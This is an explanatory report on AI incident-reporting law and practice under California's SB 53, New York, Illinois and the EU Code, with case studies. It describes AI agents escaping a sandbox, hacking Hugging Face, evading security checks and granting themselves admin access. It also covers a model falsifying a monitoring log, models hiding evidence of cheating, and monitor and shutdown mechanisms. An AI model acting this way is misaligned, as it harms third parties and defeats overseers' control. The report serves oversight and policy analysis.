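Audits and embedded assessments take months, and officials may need to know about a dangerous event within days. The state laws therefore require every frontier developer, large or small, to report any **critical safety incident**. AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 and the New York State Senate text list the same four kinds:

1. **Weight theft:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
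2. **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. **Loss of control:** a frontier model gets out of control and causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception:** a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

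Illinois also requires reports of critical safety incidents, as LawAI notes. Its act largely copies California's definitions, so the same events should count there.

Deception is the only type of incident that can be reportable before any harm has happened. Weight theft and loss of control are reportable if they lead to even one injury, including a minor one.

The catastrophe clause is harder to interpret. The statutes define catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, so presumably the risk has materialised only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or property losses exceed $1 billion. Suppose a terrorist makes a nerve agent with a model's expert help and kills ten people. Nobody stole the weights, the model did what its user asked, and it didn't deceive its developer. On this reading, the developer would not have to report the attack. The wording is ambiguous, though,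 and a court might decide that any harm counts if the attack could foreseeably have killed more than 50.

The duty of urgent disclosure applies only to critical safety incidents. A weapon that hasn't yet harmed anyone doesn't count as one unless the model also deceived its developer. The legislature's own analysts seem to have expected the law to cover more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of an incident that a company would have to disclose to law enforcement at once.

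The committee's analysis helps explain the mismatch. It describes the purpose of reporting as dealing with potential harms before they become catastrophes, but it also records that lawmakers had responded to the bill's opponents by narrowing some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm.

California uses a slightly wider definition in the part of SB 53 that protects employees. Under this definition, weight theft also counts if it results in property damage or loss, and the model doesn't have to have passed the computing threshold for a frontier model. The definition helps determine which employees the act protects, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it doesn't require the company to report anything. An engineer who guards against thefts that would cause property damage or loss but injure nobody is therefore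 protected, although the company wouldn't have to report such a theft.

### Serious incidents under the EU Code

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must report **serious incidents**, a much broader category. Under the European Commission's text, they must report if their model's involvement led, even indirectly, to one of the listed harms, or if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that it did. New York likewise requires a report once a company has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, whereas California's duty begins when the company discovers one.

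| Event | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Only if death or bodily injury results | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Cyberattack by a model | Only if it fits one of the four kinds | Yes, if serious |
| One death | Only if it results from weight theft or loss of control | Yes, if the model's involvement led to it |
| Serious damage to property | Only in a catastrophe costing more than $1 billion | Yes |
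| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if it fits one of the four kinds | Yes, if serious and irreversible |
| A model deceiving its developer | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not listed on its own |
| Near miss | No | Only as background to a serious incident |

The state laws are broader in one respect. If a model secretly disabled its monitoring but did no damage, the developer might have to report the incident in California, though probably not under the Code.

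The Code defines a **near miss** as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories don't have to report a near miss on its own. If a serious incident occurs, they must report any patterns from their monitoring that seem connected to it, which may include data on near misses. They can leave this information out of the initial report. The AI Office may therefore learn of warning signs only after a serious incident has occurred.

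The Code at least requires companies to keep the evidence. According to its recitals, information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before the company notices anything wrong.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that AI agents running on these models got out of their closed test environment and reached the internet. They were trying to solve the test and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI noticed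 suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day that its own models were probably responsible, and made the incident public on 21 July.

The attack caused no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, so it could qualify only under the deception clause. The statute excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

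It is less certain whether the agents used "deceptive techniques". An independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The agents also gave themselves administrator accounts on one of OpenAI's internal services. California doesn't define deception, and getting past a check isn't always deceptive. The Code's definition includes evading oversight, and the agents' conduct would probably qualify under a definition like that.

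The clause also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", and its technical report describes the agents' abilities as a critical shift in the security landscape. These descriptions are hard to reconcile with the view that the attack showed no material increase in risk. OpenAI could answer that the agents had a narrow aim, and that the model mainly responsible was a prototype it never intended to release and has since deactivated. But the definition of catastrophic risk covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it.

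State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. LawAI says it is "far from clear" whether reporting laws applied, which seems more accurate.

Some authorities heard about the attack anyway. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities about the attack.

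The European duty to report depends partly on which model was involved. The Next Web points out that the duty begins when a model is placed on the market, and the research model never was. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved. OpenAI tested a version with reduced safeguards, and the Code generally treats such versions as part of the same model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, OpenAI probably had to report the model's role to the AI Office.

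### The September research model and the Cathedral intrusion

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second event, in which a research model gained limited internet access. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. If internet access was all the model gained, this was a near miss, because it resembled the first stage of the Hugging Face attack without the harm that followed. California would require a report only if the model had gained access by deceiving OpenAI, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The Code's list of serious incidents doesn't include internet access by itself, and the European duty may not cover a research model that isn't on the market.

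In the third event, an outside security start-up, Cathedral, used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, October 2026). Cathedral said the agents took less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the company's bug bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

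According to Anthropic, the intruders never reached the weights, so the weight-theft clause doesn't apply. The loss-of-control clause doesn't apply either, because the agents were doing what Cathedral wanted and nobody was hurt. The deception clause concerns a developer's controls on its own model, and a payroll system isn't such a control. Under the Code, the company whose model was involved in a serious cyberattack must report it. If Cathedral's agents ran on a rival's model, the rival, rather than Anthropic, might have to report the intrusion. Ordinary data-breach laws could still apply to the customer details.

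Outsiders can't tell from California's public records whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported these two events to Cal OES. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, and the yearly summaries that begin in 2027 will contain only anonymised, combined information.

### Stolen weights and a falsified log

In a hypothetical case, a thief copies a frontier model's weights in March, and the developer discovers the theft two days later. California and New York don't require a report because nobody has been hurt. In August, a criminal gang uses the stolen copy to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The theft is now reportable because it resulted in a death, but only if the developer learns that the gang used its model.

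By then the thief has had the weights for five months, and the state has lost its chance to warn hospitals. The provision for urgent disclosure of imminent danger would not have applied sooner, because it also requires a critical safety incident. Under the Code, the theft itself would be reportable in March. A Californian developer would have to report it then only if it had committed to doing so in its own framework.

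In the second case, a company gives a model a routine programming test. The model can't complete the task, so it falsifies the log that a monitoring program reads, and the program records a pass. This is deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The exclusion for evaluations doesn't apply because the company designed the test to measure programming skill. It would apply if testers had left the log exposed to see whether the model would tamper with it.

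The company must then decide whether the falsified log shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. Cheating on a programming test is trivial, but a model that can fool its monitor might also hide something much worse. The statute doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase. If the baseline is the company's previous assessment, a company that already expected its model to deceive it would have less to report than one that had not.

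A company's own documents may help settle whether an incident showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. A developer that raised its own estimate of that risk because of incidents during tests, as Anthropic did in August, can't easily argue that the incidents showed no increase, though it could still say that the increase wasn't material. A model's deception must also be aimed at the developer to count, so the fake accounts that Anthropic's Mythos 5 used in July would not count, because they deceived an outside programmer.

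### Whether near misses should count

The lead-up to the Hugging Face attack is the best argument for reporting near misses. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, or had failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw cases of agents using the internet without permission.
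- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI took it offline and restarted its hacking tests two days later.
- On 8 July, agents reached the public internet again.

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. If near misses had been reportable, the June alert might have triggered a duty to report. The report would then have been due by 30 June under New York's 72-hour rule, or by 12 July, in the middle of the attack, under California's 15-day deadline.

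California couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests. But the technical report says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't appreciate at the time how significant the agents' communication with one another was. Having to explain the alert to the state might have made them recognize its significance.

Officials could also compare reports from different companies. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web. KQED observes that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

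The main practical objection is over-reporting. The Business Software Alliance's complaint about vague terms would apply more strongly here, since "could have happened" is vaguer than anything in the final law. Suppose a company runs five million tests a year, and a model tries to get round a restriction in one of every 10,000. If each attempt counts as a near miss, the company must file 500 reports a year. Cal OES has to review every report a developer submits, so it could easily miss an important warning among hundreds of unimportant ones.

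Companies also worry about legal exposure, because a report gives officials a written account of what went wrong. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face attack, it would probably have broken the federal law against computer hacking. Reporting a near miss could also reveal that a company had broken its own framework. If every discovery created a legal risk, some companies might monitor their models less closely.

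The Code partly addresses this problem by stating that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". SB 53 contains no such statement. Adding one would be easy, but it would not stop a prosecutor from using the facts in a report. A stronger protection would limit that use, at the risk of shielding careless companies.

A short list of specific reportable events would avoid much of the over-reporting. It could cover cases where someone copies weights without authorisation, or where a model gains unauthorised access to the internet or another organisation's systems, or disables its own monitoring. Companies could report lesser events as quarterly totals. The list would have covered the unauthorised internet access in May and the September event, without requiring a report for every failed attempt. New York could probably adopt such a list by rule, but California would need to change its statute.

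California's lawmakers want to review SB 53 less than a year after it took effect, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). AB 1 would add recursive self-improvement to the definition of catastrophic risk. This could widen the catastrophe and deception clauses, which both depend on that definition, even if lawmakers left the rest of the incident definition unchanged. The change would not by itself require a company to report a theft of model weights that had not yet led to an injury.

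## Incident response and reporting deadlines

When a frontier model causes or threatens harm, its developer has to stop the harm and fix whatever allowed it, and may also have to report the event to the authorities. The American state laws set deadlines for reporting but let the company decide how to respond. Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy, a large developer's framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A smaller frontier developer has to report incidents but doesn't need a response plan.

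OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how general such a description can be. In it, OpenAI says it has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which tells staff how to judge the severity of an event and which teams to notify, and a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. The framework sets no time limits for the response and doesn't say who can stop a model. OpenAI has been more specific in posts and incident reports since August 2026, but SB 53 may not bind it to those statements.

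### From the first alert to the repair

OpenAI says the ways it may detect an incident include automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. As OpenAI described it in August, the monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity.

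Some behaviour takes much longer to detect. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the earliest of six cases OpenAI published in September happened the previous October. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour observed in the last six months, so the company apparently noticed the earliest one months late.

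The next step is triage, in which staff decide whether an alert is real and how serious it is. At OpenAI, a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stopping by default makes sense when a halt costs far less than a breach. If an hour's halt costs $100,000 and would prevent a breach costing $50 million, halting is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds

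$100,000 / $50,000,000 = 0.2%.

A company should name one person on every shift who can stop any job without asking permission, because if three teams receive the same alert, each may wait for the others. The state laws don't require this. Under OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI designed that process for decisions about safeguards and releases, and it would be too slow to stop an agent that is already breaking into another company's servers.

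The incident of 20 September 2026, in which a research model reached the internet, shows how a failed shutdown can delay the response. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff exceeded it by about two hours.

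Containment can now be much faster once someone decides to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if Control Room goes down, so a model couldn't keep running by disabling it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, adds that the halt doesn't depend on researchers building a stop function into each program. The delay comes from temporarily stored permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

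OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work on a single mathematical problem. A group that size would do 10,000 × 35 / 3,600 ≈ 97 hours of work in 35 seconds, and 25,000 hours in two and a half hours. Eliminating the 35-second delay would therefore help much less than making sure that someone gives the order promptly.

A company can also contain an incident in ways other than stopping a job. If customers are already using the model, the company can suspend an account or withdraw the model altogether, though withdrawal also hurts customers who depend on it. It can also roll back to an earlier version, or secure the weights by revoking passwords and closing the connections through which a thief, or the model itself, might copy them. After the September incident, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run. None of these measures can retrieve what has already left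 the company. A program that an agent started on someone else's server may keep running after the agent stops, so the company also has to trace what the agent did elsewhere.

Before repairing anything, staff should copy the logs, the prompts, the model's written reasoning and the exact version of the model, although SB 53's section on incidents doesn't require this. They should store the copies where the model can't alter them. In the cases that Fried and Sabin describe, models left instructions for their future selves to hide evidence of cheating. One unreleased model also wrote directions to ignore developer messages into the summaries it kept of its own work, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.

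The company also has to notify the people affected, which can take far longer than containing the incident. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 and that the authorities were not told until September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records.

Finally, the company looks for the root cause and corrects it. According to OpenAI's report on the September incident, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption failed because of a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches website names to network addresses. Monitoring did detect the escape, but the automatic shutdown that should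 have followed did not work. If OpenAI had fixed only the filter, the next escape might have lasted just as long.

OpenAI has since added two independent layers of blocking, according to 日本時事新聞. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet and break through the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has got through, the system pages security staff and stops the job automatically. An automatic stop failed in September, so OpenAI needs to test this one as regularly as it tests the containment. OpenAI's framework is less firm about learning from incidents. It says only that the company may conduct a retrospective "if needed".

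### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI halted work on its most capable models several times in 2026, and accounts differ on the number because they group the halts differently. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack in July, it stopped its frontier models from producing output in any research job that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. On 18 August, it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold then.

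OpenAI says its next pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, but it seems to have paused in two steps. It stopped the affected training run on 20 September and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that this wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents on Friday 25 September. Other powerful models may therefore have kept running with the same faulty filter for up to five days.

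OpenAI made resuming conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap and on doing more red-teaming. Stating conditions in advance makes it harder to restart just because a delay has become expensive. But OpenAI also judged whether it had met them, and no state law required it to pause or to get approval before restarting. OpenAI told Condon that it expects to have to "hit pause" again.

### The deadlines

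The state laws give companies one deadline for every critical safety incident, while the EU Code of Practice sets different deadlines for different harms.

| Regime | First report due | Clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | discovers the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
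| Illinois | 72 hours | learns facts that support such a belief |
| EU Code: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code: a death | 10 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |

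California and New York also require faster reporting in emergencies. A developer that learns that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction.

California's statute gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, although an analysis by the California State Assembly describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. Under the statute, a company with poor monitoring might discover an incident a year late and still report it on time. Closer monitoring will give a company more deadlines to meet, because it will discover more incidents.

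New York's two starting points could also cause disputes. The better reading is that the 72 hours run from whichever comes first. Otherwise a company could postpone the deadline by delaying its own conclusion, and the test of reasonable belief would have no effect. But the text from the New York State Senate joins the two with "or", so a company might argue that it can wait for a formal determination and count from then.

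### An injury discovered on 1 March 2028

Suppose a developer's research agent stops obeying commands while operating a laboratory robot on the evening of 29 February 2028, and breaks a technician's wrist. The developer learns of this at 09:00 on Wednesday 1 March. It also sells the model in New York, Illinois and the EU. The states require developers to report a loss of control that causes bodily injury, and the injury is probably serious enough to be reportable under the EU Code.

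| Due | Recipient | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 2 March, 09:00 | Police or another suitable authority | A warning, if the agent still controls a robot that could seriously injure someone |
| Saturday 4 March, 09:00 | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services; Illinois's emergency management agency | First report |
| Thursday 16 March | Cal OES; the EU AI Office | First report |
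| Thursday 13 April | EU AI Office | Update, if the incident is unresolved and the company filed its first report on 16 March |
| 60 days after the incident is resolved | EU AI Office | Final report |

The first full reports would be due on a Saturday, so the company needs someone who can file them at the weekend. If the technician died, the European deadline would be earlier, on 11 March.

California and New York ask for four things in the report. For this incident, the company could write:

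1. **Date:** 29 February 2028.
2. **Why it qualifies:** the company lost control of a frontier model, which caused bodily injury.
3. **Short description:** a research agent stopped obeying commands while operating a laboratory robot and broke a technician's wrist.
4. **Internal use:** yes.

The EU Code requires more in the first report. The company would also have to identify the model, describe the victim's injury and the chain of events, and say what evidence it has of the model's role. It would then explain what it has done or plans to do in response, and recommend any action the authorities should take. It could leave the root-cause analysis for a later report.

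California's deadline may be later if the company is unsure at first. Suppose a hospital calls on 1 March with credible details, but engineers don't confirm that the agent caused the injury until 8 March. New York's deadline would still be 4 March, because the call gave the company grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 8 March and so had until 23 March to report it.

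### Who receives the reports

In California, Cal OES takes reports from developers and the public through a secure online portal run by its Cybersecurity Integration Center. The office must review every incident report from a developer, but it can choose whether to review one from the public. A contractor who saw the robot injure the technician could therefore file a report, but the office would not have to review it.

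Cal OES does not state on its portal page how many reports it has received. The public knows that Cal OES considered the Hugging Face attack below the reporting threshold, but that reveals very little about how often companies use the portal.

Both California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Cal OES and California's attorney general may send the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. New York's office may send a report to other governmental entities after considering matters such as the severity of the incident and any continuing danger, and it must consider sending the report to the attorney general. It may also weigh trade secrets and security risks but, unlike the California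 officials, doesn't have to.

California's list doesn't include foreign governments, and it is unclear whether "appropriate state agencies" covers agencies in other states. Neither law expressly provides for warning a private company or hospital. If a report revealed that an agent had planted malicious code in a hospital's systems, officials might have to find another legal basis for sharing the report with the hospital, or rely on the developer to warn it.

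From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report for the legislature and the governor with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's office must do the same from 1 January 2028. These reports may contain little about individual events, but a total, even if it were zero, would show whether companies had reported anything in a year when they publicly disclosed a series of escapes, or whether the definition had excluded nearly all of them.

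### Federal rules in place of state ones

California and New York each let a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The state must designate the document by regulation, and the developer then declares that it intends to follow the document.

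A developer that chooses to follow a designated federal standard and then breaks it also violates the state law. Since a guidance document can qualify, an otherwise voluntary federal standard could become binding on a company that chose it. The state must revoke the designation if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions.

New York requires the company to send the state's office a copy of each federal report when it sends the original. California doesn't, and the federal standard needn't require any report to the state. Cal OES could therefore designate a federal system and stop receiving incident reports directly. Its yearly report would then leave out incidents that only federal officials had reviewed.

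### Speed against accuracy

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI began treating the events that led to the Hugging Face attack as a security incident on 5 July 2026. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 52 days later. If those events had been reportable and the reporting period had started on 5 July, New York's deadline would have been 8 July and California's 20 July. Neither would have allowed time for the full account. California's longer deadline is still too short for a thorough investigation, so it mostly delays the warning.

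An early report will sometimes be wrong. Staff may blame the wrong model or overlook a second victim, and officials may act on the mistake. The good-faith exception protects a company that makes a reasonable mistake. The state laws also let the company file an amended report when it learns more, but they don't require one, so a company could report within 72 hours that it was still investigating and never tell the state what it found.

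The EU Code handles this better by requiring signatories to update the AI Office at least every four weeks while a serious incident is unresolved, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports take more staff time, and a small team may have to write updates while still trying to contain the problem. But officials can treat the first report as provisional because they know when to expect a fuller one.

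OpenAI's voluntary process for publishing cases of model misbehaviour also has stages. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI promises to publish it within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, take longer, though OpenAI may issue an early notice. The Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish, according to 日本時事新聞.

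This timetable can't replace the legal one. If staff flagged the robot injury on 1 March 2028 and OpenAI's 12-day track applied, publication would be due on 17 March, a day after California's deadline and nearly two weeks after New York's. A company that runs both processes has to make sure its lawyers don't wait for the slower one.

### What an agency can do with a report

A report can meet California's minimum requirements without showing whether anyone is still in danger. It need not name the model, explain what caused the incident or say whether the company has stopped it. SB 53 doesn't expressly let Cal OES demand those details, inspect the company's systems or order a halt. The office can pass the report on and use its ordinary emergency role to alert other services. That would help more with a suspected chemical release than with a misbehaving model on a company's own servers. AB 1,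 the California bill introduced in December, would let the office order a suspension.

The 24-hour warning has a different weakness, because the developer chooses which authority to tell. It might call a local police department about an AI agent that is interfering with a water plant, when no one on duty there can assess the threat. Neither state law requires the police to alert the AI regulator, and Cal OES might not hear from the company for another two weeks. Requiring developers to copy each 24-hour warning to the state office would close this gap and give them almost no extra work.

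New York is better placed to get useful reports because its office could require fuller ones by rule. In the EU, the first report already includes the company's recommendation for what the authorities should do. An official with no background in AI could start from that recommendation, although the company may be reluctant to recommend anything that would interrupt its business.

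## Board oversight and employee reports

A company's executives decide whether to release a model, and its board of directors supervises the executives. The American frontier laws let each company choose how that supervision works. A company's framework must describe the "internal governance practices" that make sure staff carry out the rest of it. The wording is the same in AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 and the New York State Senate text. Neither law requires a board committee, a chief risk officer or a vote by directors before a release.

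A company can bind itself to more board oversight by promising it in its framework, for example by committing to have a committee of outside directors review every frontier model. If it promises only that "senior leadership oversees safety", the directors could go a year without discussing safety and the company would still have complied.

SB 53's one direct link to the board is its rule on employee reports. Large developers must let certain employees report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, but it isn't forbidden to, so the accused might still lawfully see it. Directors don't have to discuss or reply to what they receive.

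An AI incident can escalate much faster than quarterly reports reach a board. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI staff found that AI agents had taken over an internal service, and the attack on Hugging Face began six days later. If an employee had filed a report on 5 July, and the company sent reports to its board at the end of each calendar quarter, the directors would have read it on 30 September.

### Four responsibilities in the EU Code

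The EU Code of Practice is much more specific. Under Commitment 8 of the European Commission's text, signatories assign four responsibilities for systemic risk, and the text gives examples of who could hold each. The last column of the table below applies them to an invented company that is about to release a model with strong biology skills.

| Responsibility | Who could hold it | What that person or body might do |
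|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A risk or audit committee of the board, or an independent council | Ask why the estimated risk has doubled since the last model |
| Ownership | The head of research or head of product, with managers below them | Get the biology filters repaired, and lead the response if someone misuses the model |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer, or a vice-president in charge of the framework | Run the risk assessment, and challenge the head of product's view that the filters are good enough |
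| Assurance | The head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Check a sample of test records and tell the committee whether the process worked as described |

The executive who monitors the risk must not also run research or product development. Otherwise the person who wants to launch the model would also judge whether the launch was safe.

A signatory that follows all four examples, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met this part of the Code. It may organise itself differently if it shows that its arrangement is suitable. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy has a comparable post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, which the company gave in October 2024 to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. If one person held both jobs and the Code's monitoring role, Anthropic could not rely on the presumption. A scientist who knows the models well may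 notice problems that a separate risk officer would miss, but in this combined role would also be reviewing their own department's work.

The Code also has the management bodies make sure that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a safety team can't test a model properly if product teams are already using the machines it needs.

Finally, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code lists signs of this, such as leaders explaining the framework to staff, staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. CSET thinks the safety chapter as a whole goes far beyond current industry practice. The experts who chaired its drafting still thought European legal protections for whistleblowers were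 too limited and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel, which it opened in November 2025.

### How the Californian employee channel works

SB 53 protects **covered employees**, meaning employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A staff red-teamer clearly qualifies, and so does an engineer who runs AI agent monitoring.

A covered employee can report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must tell these employees about their rights and may not use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel.

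Once an employee has used the channel, the company must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. It therefore needs a way to write to someone whose name it doesn't know, such as a website where the employee logs in with a case number. The law doesn't set a deadline for finishing the investigation, so a company could report every month for a year that the matter is still under review.

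An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe", which is a stricter test. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded suspicion might therefore have no protection under this act if colleagues work out who made the report.

Protection also depends on who receives the report. The act covers reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or to Cal OES, the emergency office that receives the companies' own incident reports.

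Suppose a covered employee tells the attorney general in March that her company skipped a biological weapons test promised in its framework. The company dismisses her in April, citing poor work. If she sues, the court decides in two steps:

1. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The timing would help, and so would an email in which her manager complained about the report.
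2. If she succeeds, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

The second test is much harder to meet than the first. Two written warnings from the previous autumn might satisfy it, but a bad review written in late March probably wouldn't. The difference is reasonable because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

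If an employee wins her case, the court can order the company to pay her reasonable legal fees. She can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, and the court must consider whether her treatment would deter colleagues from speaking up. The company can't suspend the order by appealing. From 2027, the attorney general must publish combined, anonymous information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed. Reports made only through a company's own channel won't be included.

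### Does it cover too few people?

Critics of SB 53 say that most employees fall outside its definition of a covered employee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards critics had sought. A researcher who trains models may learn of a danger before any safety specialist, but isn't obviously responsible for managing the risk of incidents. An outside red-teamer on a contract isn't an employee.

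SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, which narrows the gap. That law protects any employee who reports a breach of a statute, including SB 53, to a government agency. Employees outside SB 53's definition therefore lose protection mainly when they report a danger that breaks no law. This matters a good deal because SB 53 lets a company release a dangerous model if its own framework allows it, so many of the most important warnings may concern lawful conduct.

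Missing a correct warning could do far more harm than receiving mistaken reports, which the officials and managers who receive them can discard. This is a reason to prefer a wider definition to the narrow one, even if it would bring in many mistaken reports containing trade secrets and specialists are better judges of catastrophic risk.

From 1 January 2027, Illinois applies the same definition of a covered employee as California and requires the same anonymous channel. The channel's monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors match SB 53's requirements almost word for word, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the channel as going beyond California's approach. The difference is in Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which the Illinois General Assembly text amends and reproduces. The Act protects any employee who reports, in good faith, a "substantial and specific danger" to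 public health or safety, whether or not the danger is catastrophic, and expressly protects an employee who goes straight to a board member.

The amendment protects any employee who discloses a breach of the new AI act in good faith. It doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. Read literally, it could cover an employee who tells a newspaper, though a court might read it more narrowly.

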